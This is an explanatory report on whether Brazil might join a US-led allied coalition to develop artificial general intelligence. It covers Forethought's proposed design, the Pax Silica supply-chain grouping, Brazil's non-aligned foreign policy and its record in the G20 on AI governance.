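# Brazil as a Prospective Member of an Allied AGI Coalition

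## Allied AGI coalitions, legitimacy and Brazil's position today

An allied AGI coalition is a proposed project in which the United States and a limited group of partner states would jointly oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. No such coalition exists. Private companies, most of them American, build the strongest AI models, and the governments that might join have so far signed only looser agreements about chips, minerals and energy. Several writers argue that governments should settle the coalition's design in advance, in case political opinion shifts quickly.

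Membership is a large part of a coalition's design. Nearly every proposal begins with the United States and its close allies, which leaves out most of the world's people. Brazil is the most populous country in Latin America and a democracy with close ties to both Washington and Beijing, which makes it an obvious candidate for a coalition that wanted to look less like a club of rich allies.

### The case for building AGI together

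The most concrete published design is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to very advanced AI. It specifies who would hold how many shares, so a reader can work out what a given country would get. Forethought presents the note as work in progress, from a line of research that its author does not plan to continue, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

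The note compares an allied project with three alternatives. If the US government built AGI alone, nothing outside the country would check its power, and somebody might use the technology to set up a dictatorship. Partners with real control would make that harder. They might also bring enough money and chips to give the project a comfortable lead, which would let it pause when something looks dangerous. The drawbacks are more bureaucracy and more people who could leak secrets.

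The second alternative is regulated private development. An allied project could improve on this by holding a monopoly, so that companies no longer neglect safety problems as they race each other. A monopoly also concentrates power and may slow innovation, and the note lists both as drawbacks.

The third is a project under the United Nations. Forethought concedes that this would be more legitimate than an allied project and more likely to include China. It still tentatively prefers an allied project because it thinks governments might really agree to one, and because an allied project would concede less to authoritarian states and could not be deadlocked by the Security Council.

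On this account, most of the gain comes from a monopoly on AGI development, at least for a while, and from some protection against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. A handful of well-placed allies could supply both, so neither requires Brazil or a large membership. The case for including Brazil has to rest on something else, usually legitimacy.

### Nine founders and everybody else

The note's proposal is modeled on Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and a small group of other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Many more countries joined later. A few democracies would first form a group to strengthen their bargaining position, then make a deal with the United States. Other countries would be invited after that.

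Five of the nine proposed founders are the Five Eyes: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They already have arrangements for sharing sensitive intelligence, which a project would need if it had to guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which a thief could copy). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because the world's chip supply chain depends on them. The Dutch firm ASML, for instance, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Such states could threaten to withhold equipment if the United States went ahead alone.

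Taiwan manufactures a large share of the most advanced chips and would easily pass that test, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. This is already one diplomatic exception to the criteria, which is relevant to any country hoping for another.

The nine countries have about 760 million people between them, roughly one in eleven worldwide, and none is in Latin America, Africa or South Asia. The note describes the founding group as "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and defends it only as perhaps the one feasible way to get any meaningful international control, since the likely alternative is a single country making every decision.

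Brazil does not appear in the note, and no other published AGI proposal appears to name it as a founder either.

Countries outside the nine could still join. Any government or very large company could buy equity in stages from a pool of 23 percent and receive a proportional share of the profits. Governments that bought in, but not companies, would also get votes, and a country with more than one percent of the investment would get a seat on the board. Members could buy frontier chips. In return, they would have to stop training models with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training) unless the project approved the run and could check that the model would not help to automate AI research. Existing members could still vote to exclude an applicant willing to meet these terms.

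Some things would not be for sale. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and the other founders would get protections against it that later members would lack:

- major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need the agreement of two thirds of the founders;
- the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches in the project's data centers;
- each founder would hold a fragment of the encrypted weights, if engineers could make that work.

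A later member would have a vote, but no hand on the switch.

A state that did not join could remain a "country in good standing" if it trained no model above the threshold without permission and refrained from cyberattacks and other aggression against members. In exchange it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of equity. Countries that refused these terms would be shut out of all AI-related trade. Forethought calls this sharing fairer, but its main purpose is enforcement, since outsiders who profit from the arrangement have less reason to steal model weights or start a rival project.

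Brazil's equity share would be small. The plan reserves 10 percent of the equity for countries in good standing, half of it split equally by country and half by population. If every country outside the nine qualified, Brazil would have about 213 million of the roughly 7.4 billion people in those countries. It would get about 0.14 percent of the project from the population half and 0.03 percent from the equal split, or about 0.17 percent in total. If the project made a trillion dollars a year in profit, Brazil's share would be $1.7 billion, or about eight dollars per Brazilian. Access to the models might well be worth far more than the dividend.

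### Pax Silica, the nearest existing group

No government has adopted anything like this plan. The closest existing arrangement is Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI supply chains. The State Department launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025, when the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration. According to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington technology-policy institute ITIF, the members cooperate on critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and want to rely less on vulnerable suppliers. That largely means relying less on China, according to Jewish Insider's report from the group's second summit, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

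When the EU signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gave its purpose as stronger silicon supply chains and better coordination among trusted partners. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) describes the declaration as non-binding. Pax Silica does not develop AGI, and its signatories do not jointly train a model, own shares in a laboratory or vote on what a company may release.

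Pax Silica has still grown fast. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined in January 2026, and nine more parties joined around the June summit. India and the Philippines are also members. *Waico e Pax Silica* (2026), a report by Brazil's public news agency, Agência Brasil, published in NovoEste, put the membership at 23 countries and the European Union on 1 August. ITIF counts 25 signatories by August, and the difference is probably Italy, which signed on 31 July.

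Two other documents accompany the declaration, and the one on the more sensitive subject has fewer signatories. The first is a statement on AI opportunity, which promotes innovation and access to AI. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 35 governments as signatories. The second is the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, on stopping the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that only ten states signed it: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK.

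Seven of the nine founders have signed the Pax Silica declaration. Canada and New Zealand, both members of the Five Eyes, have not. Only five of the nine are among the San Francisco ten, and three of the other places went to India, Qatar and the UAE, none of which has a mutual-defense treaty with the United States. Washington seems to choose its AI partners more for what they can supply or pay for than for alliance membership or old intelligence ties. That is mildly encouraging for Brazil, although sharing control over AGI would be a much bigger step than sharing a promise to protect technology.

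It is unclear whether membership in Pax Silica is worth much yet. Bean supports the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but finds few tangible results. There is a training program with Stanford University and a logistics pilot in Panama, for which the United States has promised $50 million. Bean also lists the standard complaints that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and that its membership makes little sense without Canada and Mexico. Signing has required little of governments, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence that they would accept binding limits on their own AI development.

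Brazil has not signed, though Argentina, Chile and several other Latin American governments have. It did sign the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a China-led body open to all states. According to NovoEste, the government's stated position is that Brazil should not depend on any model, Chinese or Western, and should talk to every initiative.

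### Legitimate in whose eyes?

Arguments for widening a coalition nearly always appeal to legitimacy. Here the word means a particular audience's belief that a body has the right to decide, though philosophers also use it for the right itself, whether or not anyone believes in it. A claim that Brazil would make a coalition "more legitimate" is therefore incomplete until it names the people whose minds Brazil's presence would change.

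The audiences for an AGI project want different things. A US voting majority would probably make a project acceptable to American politicians, but it would put off many people elsewhere. Leaving Taiwan out of the founding group might reassure Beijing but would offend Taipei. Forethought also considers the best AI researchers, some of whom might refuse to work for a purely American government project but agree to work for an international one. Those researchers may not care whether Brazil belongs, while a government in Africa or Latin America might care a great deal, or might see Brazil as just another large country pursuing its own interests.

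Audiences can also judge a body separately by who takes part in its decisions and by what it delivers. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, called these input and output legitimacy. A country in good standing under the plan for AGI would receive equity and access but have no say, so the plan's legitimacy would rest entirely on output. Pax Silica has so far been closer to the reverse for many of its members, who attend its summits but have gained little.

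Benefits alone may not satisfy a country like Brazil, because whoever grants a benefit can usually withdraw it. The Brazilian AI-governance specialist Ettore Arpini told Agência Brasil that if a country's main industry came to depend on ChatGPT, a decision in Washington to block access could freeze the whole economy. The plan for AGI has the same weakness, because members would vote on whether an outsider was still in good standing. An outsider that lost the vote would lose both its access and its AI trade, and it would have no vote of its own. For anyone who shares Arpini's worry, Brazil could depend on the benefits only if it took part as a member.

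This doesn't settle whether Brazil should take part. A seat with a fraction of one percent of the votes would protect Brazil very little, and a promise it could enforce by other means might be worth more. But the questions of who decides and who gains need separate answers for each audience.

### Brazil in brief

Brazil has about 213 million people, more than any other country in Latin America and more than any of the nine proposed founders except the United States. Its economy produces a little over $2 trillion a year and is around the tenth largest in the world. Its language is Portuguese, in a region that mostly speaks Spanish.

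The armed forces ruled Brazil from 1964 to 1985. The country adopted its present constitution in 1988 and has elected its presidents directly since 1989. In January 2023, supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. In September 2025, the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup. A coalition that admits only democracies could reasonably conclude from these events that Brazilian democracy is fragile, or that its courts work.

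Brazil does not belong to NATO or the Five Eyes, and it has no bilateral defense treaty with the United States like Japan's or South Korea's. It is a party to the Rio Treaty of 1947, a mutual-defense pact for the Americas, but the pact has no standing forces or joint command comparable to NATO's.

Brazil's closest formal tie to the United States is its status as a major non-NATO ally, which Donald Trump granted in July 2019. Under US law, this status makes a country eligible for certain surplus equipment, defense research projects and military contracts. It does not oblige either side to defend the other or give Brazil a right to US intelligence. Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand have the same status, but so do Egypt and Pakistan, which are not generally proposed as founders of an AGI project.

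## The case for admitting Brazil and the case for leaving it out

Nobody appears to have published an argument for or against admitting Brazil specifically to an AGI coalition. Most of the parts of such arguments exist separately, in writing about AI and developing countries, Brazilian foreign policy, and how a coalition of democracies should work. Combining them and applying them to Brazil takes some inference, and a few of the steps have no published defense.

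### Why admit Brazil

The argument for admission runs roughly like this:

1. AGI will affect people everywhere, so a project to build it needs the consent of countries beyond the rich allies that would run it. (Researchers who study AI in developing countries hold something like this about AI governance in general. Extending it to an AGI project, and to Brazil, is an inference.)
2. Brazil is a large democracy that can speak for developing countries. (Brazilian governments have long believed this.)
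3. Brazil can talk to both Washington and Beijing. (Ettore Arpini, the AI-governance specialist, holds this and thinks it valuable.)
4. A coalition that leaves Brazil out pushes it toward Chinese models and institutions. (The nearest published claim concerns US pressure on Brazil over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Extending it to AGI is an inference.)
5. So the coalition should admit Brazil.

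The demand for consent is based on how much is at stake. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, point out that colonial economies, though brutal, needed the labor of the people they exploited, while an economy run by AGI might not. In the worst case they describe, outsiders would want little from large parts of the Global South except land and natural resources. They think a milder outcome is more likely, in which today's inequalities get worse without any clear break.

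In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) warn that existing inequalities could widen because frameworks such as the OECD's AI Principles have gained momentum without most countries of what they call the Global Majority (roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania). Brazil is an imperfect example because it is one of the less excluded developing countries. Its government adopted the OECD principles in 2019 and joined the Global Partnership on AI in 2020.

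A reader could accept all this and still doubt that admitting Brazil is the answer. Adding it to the nine proposed founders would raise their share of the world's population from about one in eleven to about one in eight, while adding India instead would raise it to more than one in four. A seat for Brazil's government also wouldn't mean that the people affected had consented. Lechuga López and Lara expect well-connected elites in the Global South to stay connected to AI-driven economies while the poorest drop out, and a Brazilian governor on the project's board would presumably be one of those elites.

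Brazilian officials already believe that their country can speak for others. *Multi-Alignment as Strategy* (Stuenkel, 2025), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, links this belief to the national anthem, which calls Brazil a giant by nature. Brazil's record gives the belief some support. When Brazil chaired the G20 in 2024, it brought Egypt, Angola, Nigeria and several Latin American countries into the group's diplomatic work, and its data-protection law has become a reference for other developing countries. But none of those countries appointed Brazil as their representative, and the paper repeats a common description of Brazil within its own region, "leader without followers". Inside a coalition, Brazil could usefully raise the concerns of poorer countries, but Nigeria or Indonesia would have no reason to feel that they had agreed to anything.

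Brazil's access to both China and the West looks like a more distinctive asset. In Correio do Brasil's *Brasil rejeita ‘Pax Silica’, e integra governança global de IA* (2026), Arpini argues that Brazil could become a key player because it can move between Chinese and Western initiatives. President Lula won re-election in October 2026, and Jasimuddin (2026), in *Why Lula's Electoral Victory Matters Beyond Brazil*, expects the new term to keep the country non-aligned. Brazil's access to both sides could matter to a project intended to bring China in eventually, such as Forethought's.

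Washington and Beijing can already talk to each other, and a go-between is useful only if both sides listen. When Brazil tried to mediate in 2010, it and Turkey negotiated a nuclear-fuel deal with Iran, but within weeks the United States pushed new sanctions through the UN Security Council despite Brazil's vote against them.

### Did exclusion push Brazil toward China?

If leaving Brazil out drives it toward China, Brazil's moves toward China should mostly come after Washington has left it out of something. The events of the past two years don't fit this pattern very well.

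Brazil and China signed a batch of agreements at the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, thirteen months before Pax Silica existed. Stuenkel reports that the agreements covered AI and semiconductors. China also proposed the organization that became WAICO before Pax Silica existed, in July 2025.

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a critical minerals deal to Brazil that would reportedly have given Washington advance notice of sales of strategic mineral assets and US companies priority access. According to Xinhua's *Brazil's Lula rejects U.S. critical minerals proposal* (2026), Lula told a Brazilian radio network that his government had rejected the document without discussing it. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, but American officials have given a compatible account. Matthew Lowe, the economic counselor at the US embassy, complained that Brazil had ignored the proposals,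 according to de Paula's *EUA dizem que Brasil ignorou propostas sobre minerais críticos* (2026). The Star's *US critical minerals proposals to Brazil go unanswered as China looms* (2026) reports that Brazil did not reply to two overtures.

The events of mid-2026 fit the claim better. Washington had launched Pax Silica in December 2025 without Brazil, and Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama joined it in late June (Silva, 2026, *Argentina, Chile Join US AI-Minerals Bloc Aimed at China*). On 16 July, Brazil became one of the 29 founders of WAICO (TeleSíntese, 2026, *Brasil participa da fundação de organização internacional WAICO*). The three-week gap is suggestive, but governments don't usually decide to found an intergovernmental organization that quickly, and Brazil's interest in working with China on AI was already public.

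It isn't clear that Washington shut Brazil out of Pax Silica. Correio do Brasil reported in a headline that Brazil had rejected the group, but the article itself mentions neither an invitation nor a refusal. Brazil's signature on the WAICO agreement was a fairly light commitment. *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (Silva, 2026) describes it as a hedge, and Brazil had not ratified the agreement by November, when China became the first country to do so, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

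There is better evidence that American pressure pushes Brazil away than that exclusion would. In August 2025 the United States imposed heavy tariffs on Brazilian goods and sanctioned a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Stuenkel thinks this strengthened the view in Brazil that the country should diversify away from Washington. An earlier dispute over Huawei also suggests that pressure can fail. In 2020 American officials pressed Brazil to keep Huawei out of its 5G network, and Bolsonaro, perhaps the most pro-American president in Brazil's history, was inclined to agree. Chinese diplomats signaled that they would treat a ban as a hostile act, and the big Brazilian telecoms companies defended Huawei, whose equipment was cheap and already in their older networks. The government postponed the spectrum auction from March 2020 to 2021,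 then let Huawei take part in the 5G network, with a separate secure network for official use.

Stuenkel concludes that pressure without a sensible alternative can help China. The episode only partly supports that conclusion, because the US ambassador did offer financing if Brazil chose a supplier such as Nokia or Ericsson. Brazil declined, even though its president at the time wanted close ties with the United States. Brazil's trade with China probably influenced the decision more than anything the United States did or failed to offer.

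Exclusion from an AGI coalition could matter more than exclusion from Pax Silica, which has so far denied outsiders very little. A government cut off from AI trade, as Forethought's plan threatens, would have an obvious reason to turn to Chinese models. WAICO's supporters promote open-source AI, which any company or ministry can adapt without permission. The claim that exclusion pushes countries toward China may therefore be right for a strict coalition, but the record of 2025 and 2026 gives it little support.

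### Why leave Brazil out

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. A small group agrees faster and keeps secrets better. (Forethought holds both parts.)
2. Early seats should go to countries that the project cannot do without, and Brazil controls no bottleneck in advanced chips. (Forethought uses roughly this test to choose founders beyond the Five Eyes. Applying it to Brazil is an inference, though an easy one.)
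3. Brazil's governments decline to take sides between the United States and China. (Stuenkel documents this, the Brazilian government agrees, and some members of the US Congress put it much more harshly.)
4. A member that disagrees about the project's aims can delay its decisions, including decisions about safety. (This follows from the voting rules that Forethought proposes. Nobody has applied it to Brazil.)
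5. So the coalition should leave Brazil out, at least at first.

Brazil could still benefit from the coalition without being a member. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should secure the AI supply chain, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and share the benefits with a widening circle of countries that support it. Forethought's "good standing" status serves a similar purpose.

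#### Size and secrecy

Forethought cites Intelsat as an example of a small group that agreed quickly. Speed and secrecy are sensible concerns, but they count most against admitting dozens of countries at once. A tenth founder would add one more set of officials who could leak the project's plans or training methods. The added risk of somebody stealing the model itself would be smaller, because decrypting the weights would take the consent of two thirds of the founders, and one country's fragment would be useless alone.

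Forethought's own reason for preferring democracies gives some support to a larger coalition. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a coalition of democracies is very unlikely to be one who does. Adding another democracy, including one with Brazil's recent history, makes this even less likely.

#### Minerals instead of chips

No Brazilian company makes anything like ASML's lithography machines, but supporters of admitting Brazil usually point to its minerals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S.-Brazil Critical Mineral Partnership* (2026) ranks Brazil's reserves first in the world for niobium, second for graphite and rare earths, and third for nickel. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants mining deals, but Stuenkel gives similar figures for rare earths. The people who run Pax Silica also seem to value minerals. When Norway was about to join, Jacob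 Helberg, the US official in charge, praised its sovereign wealth fund and mineral reserves, as Banjo (2026) reported in *US to announce Norway’s inclusion in Pax Silica group*.

However, reserves give a government leverage only if it can credibly refuse to sell, and foreign buyers already seem able to get what they want without offering Brazil a seat in any coalition. In October 2026, Meadows reported in *Chefia militar dos EUA entra em projeto de terras raras no Brasil* that the US Department of War was investing in a rare-earth mine in the state of Goiás. On 1 December, the Australian company St George Mining announced a binding contract to supply rare earths from Minas Gerais to Phoenix Tailings, an American firm with Pentagon funding.

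Lula signed a law in September that is meant to keep more of the processing and manufacturing in Brazil. But as Queiroz (2026) explains in *Governo silencia enquanto EUA ampliam controle sobre terras raras brasileiras*, the government has been slow to write the detailed rules, and companies are meanwhile signing long-term contracts that don't require them to build anything in the country. Brazil does dominate the world supply of niobium, but niobium goes mostly into steel, so threatening to withhold it would put little pressure on chipmakers.

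#### The congressional warning about BRICS

On 15 December 2025, three days after the launch of Pax Silica, five House Republicans wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio about the influence of BRICS, especially China and Russia, in Latin America. In the letter's one paragraph on Brazil, they wrote that the Brazilian government "has openly embraced ties with U.S. adversaries as a member of BRICS" (Rep. Shreve's office, 2025). As evidence, they cited Lula's boast that Brazil was the top destination for Chinese investment in Latin America, the docking of Iranian warships in Brazil, and Brazil's import of billions of dollars' worth of Russian oil. They urged Rubio to build up "democratic coalitions" in the region and to work with Argentina, Ecuador, Panama and Bolivia, a list that left out Brazil, the largest democracy in Latin America.

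During the BRICS summit in Rio in July 2025, President Trump publicly threatened an extra 10 percent tariff on any country that sided with what he called the group's anti-American policies.

The letter deserves limited weight. Five of the House's 435 members don't make policy, their letter never mentions AI, and the Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026. Their facts are also selective. Stuenkel notes that Brazil opposed the BRICS expansion that began in 2023 and has declined to join China's Belt and Road infrastructure program, and that its armed forces rely on American equipment and training. India and the United Arab Emirates have both signed the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations, even though both belong to BRICS and India buys a great deal of Russian oil. The Trump administration evidently does not treat BRICS membership as disqualifying when it wants a country's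 help.

The milder claim, that Brazil avoids taking sides, is much harder to rebut. A coalition that needs its members to choose the United States over China should not expect Brazil to do so under any president. Stuenkel finds little appetite anywhere on the political spectrum for breaking with either power, and the Rio Times' *Brazil Geopolitics Explained 2026* (2026) names China as Brazil's top buyer, at $100 billion. Before the October election, de Lira's *Vitória de Flávio trocaria influência da China por EUA* (2026) reported that research centers thought a victory for Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, could weaken BRICS politically and bring Brazil into the Shield of the Americas, Trump's regional security grouping. But his father had similar sympathies and still let Huawei in.

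#### Disagreement and delay

Brazil and Washington already disagree about AI policy. The statement on AI that accompanied the June 2026 Pax Silica summit commits its signatories to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). On election night in October, Lula called for stronger digital regulation. Someone worried mainly about safety might prefer Brazil's position and want Brazil in the coalition.

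If Brazil became a tenth founder, it would need three allies to block a major decision. Two thirds of the founders must agree to such a decision, so any four of the nine could block one. With ten founders, seven would have to agree, and it would still take four to block.

As an ordinary member that bought shares, Brazil would have less influence. The United States and the other eight founders would hold at least 67 percent of the votes, just over the two thirds that a major decision also needs. Brazil's votes could affect the outcome only if a founder withheld its support and nearly every outside shareholder did too.

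The effect of a blocked vote depends on what the vote was about. Releasing a model's weights and deploying a new model are both major decisions, so a stubborn minority would mostly delay releases and deployments, which is the cautious outcome. Changing the limits on which values the AI may have is also a major decision, and delaying that change could be dangerous if the existing limits had turned out badly.

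Brazil would be most likely to vote no when members had to decide whether to strip an outside country of its good standing. Brazil has criticized the sanctions on Russia as unilateral measures that undermine multilateral norms. It would probably object to cutting off China or Russia on similar grounds, and other members with large Chinese markets might join it. This is a much stronger reason to hesitate over admitting Brazil if the coalition expects to punish rule-breakers often than if it expects to rely on rewards.

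### Four questions of fact

Both sides can accept that Brazil is a large democracy that trades heavily with China. They disagree on four questions, which evidence can at least partly answer.

1. What would Brazil contribute? Population and ore are not enough if the founders can buy the ore. Brazil also generates about 94 percent of its electricity from renewable sources, which could help it to host data centers. Its computing base is weak, however. Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a sociologist at the Federal University of ABC, told Agência Brasil that out of a grant of 10 million reais for AI work, about half would go to cloud providers such as Amazon or Huawei. The answer depends largely on whether Brazil's national AI plan for 2024 to 2028 changes this.

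2. Would its courts and government be reliable partners? Lula won the runoff by 51.79 percent to 48.21, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026), and his opponent called for the election to be annulled. PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) describes chaos at some polling places after a last-minute decision to extend voting by two hours. Trump has called the election fraudulent without offering proof, as Mendes (2026) reports in *As 'armadilhas' que Lula terá de desarmar na política externa*. An agreement on AGI would have to survive a change of government in Brasília, and it would also have to survive American presidents who dispute Brazilian elections.

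3. Are its ties to China compatible with membership? The Indian and Emirati signatures show that a BRICS country can promise to protect sensitive technology. They don't show that such a country could hold part of an AGI system's weights. Stuenkel asks whether Brazil can keep sharing intelligence with the US military while it depends on Chinese 5G equipment and Chinese electric vehicles, and finds that Brazilian analysts have been surprisingly reluctant to study the problem.

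4. Would its neighbors be swayed? Minerals offer an early hint. In September 2026 Brazil's mines ministry and CAF, the Latin American development bank, agreed to study how Chile and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, could combine their reserves and processing. Queiroz (2026), in *Brasil busca unir vizinhos diante da ofensiva dos EUA por minerais*, reports that the agreement set aside up to $120,000 for consultants, and that some of the main countries Brazil hoped to bring together had already made their own deals with Washington.

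## Why Brazil's government prefers governance open to all states

Brazil's government might turn down a seat in an AGI coalition, although most proposals assume countries would want one. President Lula wants governments to write the rules for AI in bodies that every country can join. He would have to give up that position, or at least explain the inconsistency, if Brazil joined a small group led by Washington.

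### Lula's and Amorim's case

Lula has called for "intergovernmental" governance of AI in which all states have a seat, Correio do Brasil reports. This would rule out governance by a club of trusted allies, as well as what diplomats call multistakeholder governance, in which companies and civil-society groups take part alongside governments. Lula seems to distrust the companies at least as much as the club, and he warns that AI must not become a tool of manipulation in the hands of billionaires.

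Lula gave the economic side of the argument at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) reports his complaint that a handful of conglomerates take the data of citizens, firms and public bodies and give back little income. When a few control the algorithms and the infrastructure, he said, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination".

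Celso Amorim, Lula's chief foreign policy adviser and a former foreign and defense minister, made the geopolitical case at a security conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 2026. According to The Star's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race*, he argued that AI has two poles, the United States and China, and that neither Latin America nor Europe is leading. He said that technology multiplies power, so the countries behind will feel the gap. He proposed drawing capital and technology from both countries without siding with either, and working through BRICS and with Europe, which he considers a natural ally on regulation and AI ethics.

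Amorim also separates multipolarity, in which several powers balance one another, from multilateralism, in which states act through common institutions. He thinks each needs the other, because several powers could carve the world into spheres of influence if they had no common institutions, and those institutions could become instruments of the strongest power if no others balanced it. He was not discussing AGI coalitions, but Forethought's plan would presumably trouble him on both counts, since the United States would hold most of the votes and the line between members and outsiders would closely resemble the border of a sphere of influence.

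One part of Amorim's plan already looks doubtful, because the European Union, his natural ally on AI ethics, joined the American supply-chain group by signing the Pax Silica declaration in the same month as his speech. At the same conference, Henning Speck, chief of staff at the German foreign ministry, shared the worry about a world of "two techno-spheres" but added that controlling one's own infrastructure and data requires partners.

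If Latin America is a bystander and the two leaders in the race will build AGI whatever anyone else does, a country outside the race can have either a small say in one of the projects or an equal say in a body that neither project has to obey. Supporters of an allied coalition would take the small say. Lula's government is betting that if enough countries refuse to choose a side, the leaders will have to accept common rules. The best evidence on whether this will work is what has happened in the forums where Brazil has tried it.

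### Non-alignment before AI

Brazilian writers call the government's approach "active non-alignment". Ferreira and Abdal, in *Entre o Sul Global e o multilateralismo*, define it as a strategy that combines independent decisions with constructive work in multilateral forums. This constructive work distinguishes it from neutrality. Brazil is supposed to make proposals, as it did when it offered to help mediate the war in Ukraine, though the Ukrainian government was skeptical of the offer. Foreign minister Mauro Vieira has said that Brazil will not automatically align with either side under Lula. Stuenkel's term, "multi-alignment", puts more emphasis on keeping close ties with rival powers at once, but in practice the two terms describe much the same conduct.

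Brazil's habit of dealing with governments across ideological lines predates Lula and is not limited to the left. The country's military rulers were fiercely anti-communist, yet they recognized the People's Republic of China in 1974 and Angola's Marxist government in 1975.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is probably the closest precedent for an AGI coalition. Five states kept their nuclear weapons, and everyone else promised not to build any in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. João Augusto de Araújo Castro, Brazil's ambassador in Washington, attacked the treaty in 1971 for freezing world power, and Brazil did not join until 1998. Forethought's offer to a "country in good standing" is similar because the outsider gives up the dangerous technology and gets a share of the peaceful benefits. Brazilian diplomats would recognize the similarity at once, and many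 would dislike the offer for the reason Araújo Castro gave.

But Brazil did join in the end, and in the 1990s it also entered two groups that admit new members only by consensus. It joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members restrict exports of rocket technology, in 1995 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1996. Brazil had complained for years that the missile regime blocked its space program, and its government decided that it would be better off as a member. Brazil also belongs to BRICS and the G20, neither of which is open to all states, and it has long sought a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Its preference for governance open to all states is real, but it has never kept Brazil from joining smaller groups when membership was useful.

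Ferreira and Abdal offer a narrower explanation of what Brazil resists. They point to a tradition of caution about long-term commitments that Brazil did not help create as a reason for its refusal to formally join China's Belt and Road program. Brazil still signed an agreement with Beijing in 2024 on "synergies" between the program and Brazil's own investment plans, and Chinese firms build and own infrastructure in the country. If this is the real objection, who drafts a coalition's rules would matter more to Brazil than how many countries belong to it.

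### What Brazil got from the G20

Brazil chaired the G20 in 2024 and put AI on the agenda as an issue of inequality. The G20's members include the United States, China and Russia. It works by consensus and cannot bind anyone, so its texts show roughly what the least willing member would accept.

The digital ministers met in Maceió, Brazil, on 13 September. In the G20 ministerial declaration (2024), they committed to promoting equitable access to AI and the sharing of its benefits. They were concerned that AI might widen the gaps within and between countries, so they called for cooperation on capacity building (training people and building institutions in poorer countries), joint research and technology transfer. They also mentioned access to data and computing power and the potential of open-source systems. They welcomed two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI from earlier that year, one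 sponsored by the United States and the other by China.

The passage does not oblige anyone to transfer technology. Transfer is "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms", a standard formula that lets the owners of a technology refuse. The concrete results were documents, including a UNESCO-supported toolkit for assessing how ready a country is for AI and a survey of how G20 governments use AI in public services.

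Brazil's clearest success in Maceió concerned disinformation. G20 Brazil (2024), the presidency's own news service, announced that a G20 ministers' declaration would include information integrity for the first time. The ministers gave it five paragraphs and called on platforms to be transparent and responsible. The issue matters more to Lula's government than it might to other advocates of AI governance, because the government sees regulating platforms and regulating AI as one problem.

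National leaders met in Rio de Janeiro on 18 and 19 November. The G20 Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration (2024) has 85 paragraphs, three of them under the heading of AI:

- On governance, the leaders recognized a need to "incorporate the voices of developed and developing countries". They also recognized the role of the United Nations "alongside other existing fora", and called for capacity building in developing countries.
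- On jobs, they acknowledged that AI brings opportunities as well as risks to workers' rights and well-being. They encouraged companies to consult their workers, and welcomed a decision by labor ministers to establish guidelines for the safe use of AI at work.
- On follow-up, they looked forward to discussions in a task force or similar initiative on AI under South Africa, the next chair.

The text lost some of its content between September and November. The leaders' paragraphs on AI contain nothing about computing power, open-source systems or joint research, and voluntary technology transfer appears only in a separate paragraph on research in general. The disinformation passage shrank to part of one paragraph, without the phrase "information integrity". The leaders also promised to seek a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, wording they had already used at the New Delhi G20 summit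 in 2023 and that fits poorly with Lula's speeches. But they gave the UN a more explicit role in AI cooperation than the ministers had.

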